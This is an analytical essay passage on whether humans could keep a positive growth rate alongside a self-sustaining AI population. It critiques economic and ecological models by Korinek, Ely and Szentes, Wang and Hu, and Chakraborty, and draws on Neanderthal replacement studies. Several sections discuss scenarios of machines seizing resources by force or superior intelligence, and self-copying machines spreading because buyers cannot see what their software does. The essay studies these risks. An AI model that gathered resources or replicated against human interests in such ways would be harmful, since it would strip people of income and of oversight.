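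In both Korinek's and Restrepo's models, a person earns what the machines or computing that could replace them would earn. In Restrepo's model this wage holds up because the amount of computing needed to replace a person eventually stops falling, and computing keeps its value. In Korinek's model a single machine can replace more and more people, while its wage never exceeds its upkeep. If the cost of replacing the cook fell from 60 dollars a day to 3, the cook's wage would fall with it, whatever the price of food. The cost of a given level of AI performance has dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, so there is little sign yet of the floor Restrepo assumes.

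In *Discussion*, a commentary on Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefits to workers "much less assured". They point out that rare earth minerals and other scarce materials could still limit growth. They also object that Restrepo compares full automation with none, when today's workers already live with partial automation and might be worse off if it became full.

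Neither Restrepo's model nor Korinek and Suh's includes a subsistence level, so their results don't establish whether wages would cover subsistence. Both hold the number of people constant, so low wages have no effect on population in either model.

Low wages need not mean poverty either. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to push wages down, possibly below subsistence, while most people become much better off because they also have investment income. They write for Mechanize, a company with a stake in automation. Their forecast resembles the last row of the land table, where people live well although their wages alone could not support them. Under this forecast, people without investments would gain nothing unless others shared theirs.

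### Influences outside the model

In Korinek's model, human growth depends on how many people a machine can replace, how much people and machines need for subsistence, and how much land income people keep. Several factors he leaves out of his equations could also change the sign of the human growth rate.

Human growth would depend partly on whether people could keep their share of land income, since a right to that income is only as secure as its enforcement. Korinek notes that machines could gain resources outside the market, through "brute force" or by using superior intelligence to extract income from others. If people had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of losing their share for good, they would have about a 90 per cent chance of keeping it for a century. But they would lose it eventually, and with wages below subsistence their growth rate would be negative from then on. Their long-run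 average growth rate would then be negative, even if they prospered for the first thousand years. Other people could also be a threat. Thompson and colleagues warn that the shareholders of AI firms could gain overwhelming political power, and that workers might then no longer receive the value of what they produce.

Machines could also damage the human environment, since they don't need clean air or fresh water as people do. Some damage would only raise the cost of living. If it doubled the human subsistence level in the earlier example, a 1 per cent share of land would support 0.8 per cent of the original human-only population instead of 2 per cent. Damage that money cannot repair would be more serious. In one version of Korinek's growth equation, a population grows at a fixed rate whenever income is at or above subsistence. If that rate is 1 per cent a year and pollution kills an extra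 2 per cent of people a year, the population shrinks by about 1 per cent a year, however rich the survivors are.

AI systems might instead support people deliberately, because their developers designed them to or because the law required it. A fixed total of a third of 1 per cent of output would have the same effect as the 1 per cent share of land, because each person would receive more as the population fell. A fixed payment per person would not rise as the population fell, so in the example it would have to be at least 0.67, the gap between the wage and subsistence, to keep the population from dying out.

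Fertility may not follow income. Korinek treats the link between income and population growth as relevant mainly to less developed countries. He also describes economies in which population grows at a fixed rate whatever people earn, and others in which spending on education and health care makes people more productive instead of more numerous. Suppose women have an average of 1.5 children when 2.1 would replace the population. With 30 years between generations, the population falls by about 1.1 per cent a year, and owning more land does not change this. The human invasion growth rate is negative, but competition from AI is not the cause. The population would decline even without AI, so it fails the condition that each competitor must be able to grow when alone.

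A human society may also need a minimum number of people to function, which would be an Allee effect. Korinek's equations include no such minimum. They have constant returns to scale, so a hundred people with a small plot live as well as a million people with ten thousand times as much land. But a hundred people could not staff a hospital or a university, although they might buy some of those services from the machine economy. If a human-only world could support 10 billion people, a 1 per cent share of land in the earlier example would support 200 million, and a share of one millionth would support about 20,000. That smaller population would die out, whatever its starting size, if the minimum were 50,000. If the minimum were 5,000, it could persist but could not recover from a disaster that left 1,000 survivors.

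### Whether AI systems form a population at all

One objection to comparing AI systems with a species is that people decide how many copies to make. Firms buy the hardware, engineers choose which models to run, and operators switch off systems that nobody wants. On this view, the number of AI systems depends on human demand, like the number of cars, so it makes no sense to ask whether they could invade.

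A population can have an invasion growth rate without controlling its own reproduction. People decided which horses to breed, but horses still had a growth rate, which depended on what their work was worth. The population doesn't need to be aware either. Korinek notes that a machine can absorb resources without being conscious. In Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, he calls his approach "an evolutionary view of humanity and AI".

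It matters more whether the people who choose each machine also control what happens to the population of machines. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) studies this in a model where firms choose machines purely for profit. Each machine's software determines how much of the machine's output goes into new machines, which carry the same software, and how much goes into goods for people. In an efficient economy, each machine makes one replacement and puts the rest of its output into goods. Occasionally, a small software error produces a machine that makes slightly more than one copy of itself.

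If buyers could see exactly what the software does, they would pay less for a machine that makes extra copies of itself, firms would use fewer of them, and the type would die out. But buyers usually have imperfect evidence of how a machine performs, and one that makes 1.001 copies is hard to tell from one that makes exactly 1. As the difference gets smaller, the market penalty shrinks faster than the advantage in copying. If an advantage of 1 per cent brings a penalty of 0.1 per cent, an advantage of 0.1 per cent might bring a penalty of only 0.001 per cent. Small deviations can therefore spread. Ely and Szentes prove that unless AI is perfectly transparent, the only stable outcome is that machines make nothing but machines and people consume nothing.

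People own both the firms and the electricity supply in this model, but ownership doesn't protect them as it does in Korinek's model. Machines and humans also don't compete directly. Ely and Szentes contrast their approach with that of Hendrycks (2023), who also applies natural selection to AI but focuses on the advantages AI might have over humans.

Perfect transparency is a long way off. Hadfield and Koh (2025) note in *An Economy of AI Agents* that developers train today's AI agents by methods that leave their goals and behaviour opaque. But the model also leaves every decision to firms and consumers responding to prices, whereas a government could inspect machines and scrap those that copy themselves too much. It might have plenty of time to do so, because a type with a net advantage of 0.1 per cent per generation takes about 690 generations to double in number relative to the others.

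The objection is strongest if AI systems cannot maintain themselves without people. If people have to build the power stations and repair the hardware, an AI population dies out when people do, leaving no AI resident for humans to invade. Korinek argues that an economy "of the machines by the machines for the machines" is possible. It is possible in his equations because machine labour can replace human labour completely, but the equations cannot establish whether real AI systems could run such an economy.

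## Whether the human growth rate can be estimated

The human invasion growth rate is defined only if an AI population can persist without people and has settled into a long-run state. No such population exists today, so nobody can measure the rate, and any estimate has to come from a model of one.

### Whether AI systems could be residents

A machine in Korinek's model includes its hardware, so a program that copies itself onto another computer does not count as reproducing. Ten copies that share one computer have only that computer's capacity. Adding a machine means making chips, supplying power and replacing parts that fail, and people still do much of this work. Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, lists training data, maintenance and energy among the things AI systems need from people. Bardi, in *The Limits to AIs*, a speculative essay written with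 the AI system Claude, adds that people still choose which models to deploy and copy, although he sees synthetic training data and AI-run evaluations as small steps away from this.

Machines can persist without people only if they can do every step that requires, including the one they are worst at. If they can do 99 per cent of the work of running a chip factory and nobody does the rest, the factory closes. Tests of whether an AI system can copy its own software therefore cover only one of the necessary steps.

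The AI population also appears far from its long-run state. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Governance of Technological Transition*, report that the Chinese AI market grew from 15.4 billion yuan in 2016 to 213.7 billion in 2023, or about 46 per cent a year. This evidence is indirect, because market size isn't a count of machines.

If AI systems never become able to persist without people, the human rate stays undefined, and the question becomes whether a few people could increase in an empty world. Leftover machines would complicate this for a while, because an abandoned stock would halve about every seven years at the 10 per cent annual wear that Korinek and Suh assume.

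One can still make a conditional estimate by assuming that the AI population can persist alone, adopting a model such as Korinek's, and considering what values its inputs could take.

### What can be known about each input

A person who eats 2,400 kilocalories a day uses energy at an average rate of about 116 watts. The land needed to grow that food is less certain, because it depends on diet and yields. These physical needs set only a lower bound on the subsistence income in Korinek's model.

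Biology sets an upper limit on human population growth. If every woman had eight children who all survived to have families of the same size, the population would quadruple each generation. With 28 years between generations, it would grow by about 5 per cent a year, and greater wealth could not raise this rate much without earlier births or even larger families. A hazard that kills more than an extra 5 per cent of people every year therefore makes the human growth rate negative. There is no comparable lower limit, because a disaster can kill any fraction of a population.

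Operators can read the running costs of AI systems from their bills, but these figures go out of date quickly. With α at 1/3, the outcome for invaders that live on wages changes when Am/sm (machine work per unit of upkeep, relative to the human level) passes 0.67 and again when it passes 1.5. Epoch AI found that AI costs were falling about 13-fold a year. If Am/sm rose that fast, it would go from 0.67 to 1.5 in under four months, and an estimate accurate to within 10 per cent would be out of date in two weeks. The real ratio may rise more slowly, because Epoch AI measured the price of AI performance, not the upkeep of a machine that can do any job. Even so, a precise estimate of today's costs is probably of little use.

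Relative productivity is harder to measure because researchers can only compare people and AI systems task by task. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks that take a person equal time, and AI systems can do nine of them at a hundredth of the human cost. The job then costs 10.9 per cent of what it used to, and nearly all of that pays the person who does the tenth task. If AI systems can do the tenth task just as cheaply, the cost drops to 1 per cent. Korinek's Am describes only this last case, where machines replace people completely, so measurements on the first nine tasks don't reveal its value.

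Meters and maps can show how much electricity and land data centres use. Bardi gives about 200 watts per square metre as the average sunlight at the best sites on Earth. If solar panels convert a fifth of this to electricity, a machine that draws 1,000 watts needs 25 square metres of panels. If a person's food takes 2,000 square metres of farmland, the same land could power eighty such machines. But if replacing one person took a hundred machines, the person would need less land. The comparison leaves out chip factories, mines and everything people need besides food.

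Legal ownership is easy to observe today but hard to project. AI systems own no land, so people receive all the income from it, directly or through firms and governments. Korinek suggests that large technology companies may already resemble a machine population, because they absorb resources to maintain and improve themselves while their shareholders have very little control. On that view, people control less than they own, and a land register would not show the difference. The growth rate depends on the share people keep in the long run, which can only be assumed.

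Korinek also lists possible signs of competition in the present economy, such as labour's declining share of income and rising land prices in Silicon Valley, but each could have other causes. His comparison of prices may be more useful. If the goods that machines absorb are getting cheaper faster than the goods people consume, machine subsistence is falling relative to human subsistence. Price indices could show the direction of this change even if neither subsistence level is known.

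### Chinese AI capital and the wage bill

Wang and Hu do estimate growth and competition coefficients from data. They fit Lotka–Volterra equations to AI capital, physical capital and labour in China, using eight yearly figures from 2016 to 2023. They measure AI capital by the size of the AI market, with funding raised by AI companies as a proxy, and physical capital by total investment in fixed assets. Labour is the average urban wage multiplied by the number of people in urban employment. With AI capital as x and labour as y, both in billions of yuan, their equations are

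dx/dt = x(3.742 − 0.000943x − 0.000081y)

dy/dt = y(4.481 + 0.0201x − 0.000187y)

AI capital speeds up the growth of labour, and labour slightly slows the growth of AI capital, so Wang and Hu describe AI capital as prey and labour as its predator. The two reach equilibrium at 187 billion yuan of AI capital and 44,021 billion yuan of labour. The equilibrium is a stable node, so small disturbances die away without cycles. The same pattern holds between AI capital and physical capital.

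Because y is a wage bill, pay rises count as growth, and births and deaths affect it only through employment. The wage bill nearly doubled over the period, from 22,770 to 44,650 billion yuan, while China's population hardly changed. If y were a number of people, the coefficient of 4.481 would be about ninety times the biological ceiling on the growth rate, and a small population without AI would multiply 88-fold a year.

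The coefficient is also a poor guide to how the wage bill would grow from a low level. Wang and Hu fitted their regression without an intercept, then calculated one from the remaining difference between fitted and observed values. The growth factor of 88 is one divided by that intercept, 0.0113. An intercept of 0.02 would have given a factor of 50. The wage bill was never below half its final value, so the data contain almost no information about growth from rarity.

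The invasion test extrapolates these equations far beyond the data. Without labour, AI capital would settle at about 3,970 billion yuan, nearly nineteen times the largest value in the data. Labour's invasion growth rate would then be 4.48 + 0.0201 × 3,970, or about 84 a year. At that rate, a wage bill of one yuan would exceed China's present wage bill in less than five months. AI capital's invasion growth rate against labour is 1.8 a year. Both rates are positive, so the pair passes the test, but we can't conclude anything about people from this result.

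The stability result is not much stronger. AI capital in 2023 was already 14 per cent above its equilibrium, so the equations imply that it was about to shrink. They also overstate how fast it grew. With the 2016 figures, AI capital starts growing at 1.88 a year, but in the data it grew at 0.73 over the following year. The year-by-year version that Wang and Hu fitted matches the data, with average errors of 6.3 per cent for AI capital and 1.8 per cent for labour. But a close fit is easy to get because both series rise every year and there are only seven yearly changes.

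Wang and Hu conclude from a sensitivity analysis that labour's long-run level depends mainly on AI's effect on labour and on AI's own growth. They take the coefficient −0.000081 to be AI's effect on labour, but in their equations it is labour's effect on AI. Their advice that labour policies alone may have little influence rests partly on this confusion.

### A partnership model without data

Chakraborty's model has no fitted parameters at all. It gives every person and AI system scores for physical viability, trust and social legitimacy, and gives each AI system a further score for its development. The scores change according to

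dx/dt = b − Ax − νx³

Here x is the list of scores and b is constant support from outside. The matrix A combines self-regulation, governance and conflict with the benefits that people and AI systems bring each other, and ν limits runaway growth.

This equation can't yield an invasion growth rate. The support b doesn't depend on the scores, like a steady flow of immigrants, so a positive b is enough to raise a score from zero. The scores also aren't population sizes.

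Chakraborty proves that the scores approach a single equilibrium from any starting values if self-regulation, governance and the conflict penalty together outweigh mutual benefit. Chakraborty calls this a coexistence equilibrium, but the definition requires only that the scores stop changing. Without further assumptions, the human scores there could be low or even negative.

Chakraborty simulates a reduced model with four variables: human viability, AI development, governance and conflict. The aim is "not to estimate real-world parameters". Of 1,225 starting points, 52.5 per cent led to coexistence, 40.5 per cent to AI domination and 7.0 per cent to a state with little benefit. Because the outcome depends on the starting point, the theorem about a single equilibrium can't apply to these simulations.

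The percentages depend on which starting points Chakraborty chose, so they aren't probabilities. High initial AI development usually led to domination, so a grid with more such points would have given a higher percentage for domination. Removing governance lowered the model's coexistence index from 0.991 to 0.320, and excessive governance lowered it to 0.352. Both results depend on the assumed strength of governance. The simulations help identify which assumptions matter most within the model. Coexistence was most sensitive to how much each side benefits the other, followed by conflict from unequal power.

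Chakraborty proposes replacing the assumed values with data from user studies and from AI systems in care, education and public services. Such data could measure trust or dependence, but estimating a human growth rate would also require data on how AI affects births and deaths.

### A replacement that happened once

Neanderthals disappeared within about 5,000 years of modern humans' arrival in Europe, according to *Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers* (Stanford News, 2016). This may be the closest precedent for competition between people and another intelligent population, and it too has no replicates.

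*An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans* (Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki, 2016) extends the Lotka–Volterra equations by making each species' carrying capacity depend on its level of culture. Larger populations produce more innovations, and better tools support larger populations, so each species would have two stable population sizes in the absence of the other. *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals* (Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues, 2018) uses a simpler version in which carrying capacity jumps once there are enough skilled people.

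Suppose Neanderthals and modern humans are identical, with a low capacity of 50, a high capacity of 200 and competition coefficients of 0.5. If both have the low capacity, each grows when rare at 1 − 0.5 × 50/50, or half, of its full rate, and they coexist. If modern humans reach the high capacity first, their 200 residents compete with Neanderthals as strongly as 100 Neanderthals would, which is twice the Neanderthal capacity. A rare Neanderthal population then shrinks as fast as it would grow without competition. With a competition coefficient of 0.2, it would instead grow at a fifth of its full rate. The growth rate changes sign when the coefficient is 0.25, the ratio of the two capacities, and archaeologists can't determine either capacity or the coefficient directly from bones and tools.

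Gilpin and colleagues looked for conditions under which a small modern human population with a higher culture level could exclude a larger, equally intelligent Neanderthal one. Exclusion was more likely when populations grew faster than culture changed, presumably because a small group could then multiply before it lost its skills. The model shows that replacement did not require greater intelligence, but it can't establish that culture was the cause.

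Other models produce the same outcome without any such advantage. *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) needs only chance and repeated migration from Africa, and this explanation can't be rejected for a wide range of parameters. Feldman also co-authored the competition model. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* (Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues, 2019) finds that the Neanderthal population's small size might have been enough to cause its extinction, even if Neanderthals had been identical to modern humans in cognitive, social and cultural traits. By contrast, an Institute for Basic Science press release, in Popular Archaeology's *Supercomputer model simulations reveal cause of Neanderthal extinction*, reports that in the institute's simulations only competition explains such a rapid extinction.

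The archaeological record can still set an upper limit on the invasion growth rate. In Wakano and colleagues' model, an invasion that leads to coexistence spreads at a speed of at least 2√(Dr), where r is the invasion growth rate and D is half the mean squared distance that people move per year. They cite Mellars's estimate that modern humans spread into Europe at about 0.4 kilometres a year, so r can't exceed 0.04/D. If people typically settled 10 kilometres from their birthplace, with 25 years between generations, D is 2 square kilometres a year and r is at most 2 per cent a year. If they settled 30 kilometres away, the limit is about 0.2 per cent. The model also does not include interbreeding, exchange of skills or uneven terrain.

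The speed of the extinction gives another rough figure. A population that falls from 10,000 to one individual over 5,000 years shrinks by an average of 0.18 per cent a year. Nobody alive at the time could have detected such a decline, and a slightly negative human growth rate alongside an AI population might be just as hard to notice.

### Varying the land share and machine productivity

Korinek's model can at least show which inputs change the answer most. The table gives the long-run number of people as a multiple of the human-only population. It assumes that α is 1/3 and that people get a fixed share of the income from land, however few of them there are.

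| Human share of land income | Am/sm = 0.5 | Am/sm = 1.2 | Am/sm = 2 | Am/sm = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.15 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| 1% | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| 10% | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 3.35 |

The human invasion growth rate is negative only in the three cases where no people are left. A share of 0.1 per cent is enough to make it positive.

When Am/sm is 2, a human share ten times as large supports about ten times as many people. Machine productivity can have an even larger effect. Raising Am/sm from 2 to 10 multiplies the number of people on a 1 per cent share by about 18, because land income in an economy run mostly by machines grows with the square of Am/sm when α is 1/3. If Am/sm rose by 1 per cent a year, the human share could therefore shrink by nearly 2 per cent a year without reducing the population. If α were 1/2, land income would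 grow only in proportion to Am/sm, and the share could shrink by about 1 per cent a year.

The largest value in the table should not be taken literally. It implies that a tenth of the land income could support more than three times as many people as all the land did before. The simple version of the model has only one good, so everything machines produce can serve as food. If food required farmland that machines also needed, food prices would rise and the same share of land income would support fewer people.

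Bardi's essay suggests a larger share. He estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of ice-free land is poor for solar panels but decent for people. If people kept that share of the land income and Am/sm were 2, their population would be 53 to 68 per cent of the human-only population. This range is probably too high, since land that is less useful to machines would earn less. Bardi also accepts that panels could cover this land at lower output, and his forecast that people will keep it depends on AI systems moving mostly into space.

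Assigning probabilities to the inputs still leaves the estimate dependent on assumptions. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that people keep a secure share for good, and a 10 per cent chance that Am/sm stays below 0.67 if they don't. The probability that the human growth rate is positive is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 64 per cent. Doubling the second chance to 20 per cent raises the result only to 68 per cent, because most of it comes from the 60 per cent assumed for ownership.

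All these calculations also assume that people with enough income have enough children to replace themselves. The inputs can be ranked by how much they change the answer:

1. Whether a prosperous human population would grow at all. If it wouldn't, the human rate is negative whatever people own.
2. Whether people keep a secure share of land income. If they do, the rate is positive for every value of Am/sm.
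3. Whether Am/sm is above or below 0.67. This determines the sign only if people have no secure share.
4. The size of the share, the size of Am/sm and the value of α. These determine how many people there are, which could also affect the sign if a society needs a minimum number to function.
5. The biological ceiling on growth. This affects only how fast a small population recovers.

The size of the growth rate is harder to determine than its sign. With a secure share, a very small population would be very rich, so its growth rate could approach the ceiling of about 5 per cent a year if fertility rose with income. Without a share, and with Am/sm at 2, the population shrinks at a rate that depends on how births and deaths respond to poverty, which Korinek does not specify.
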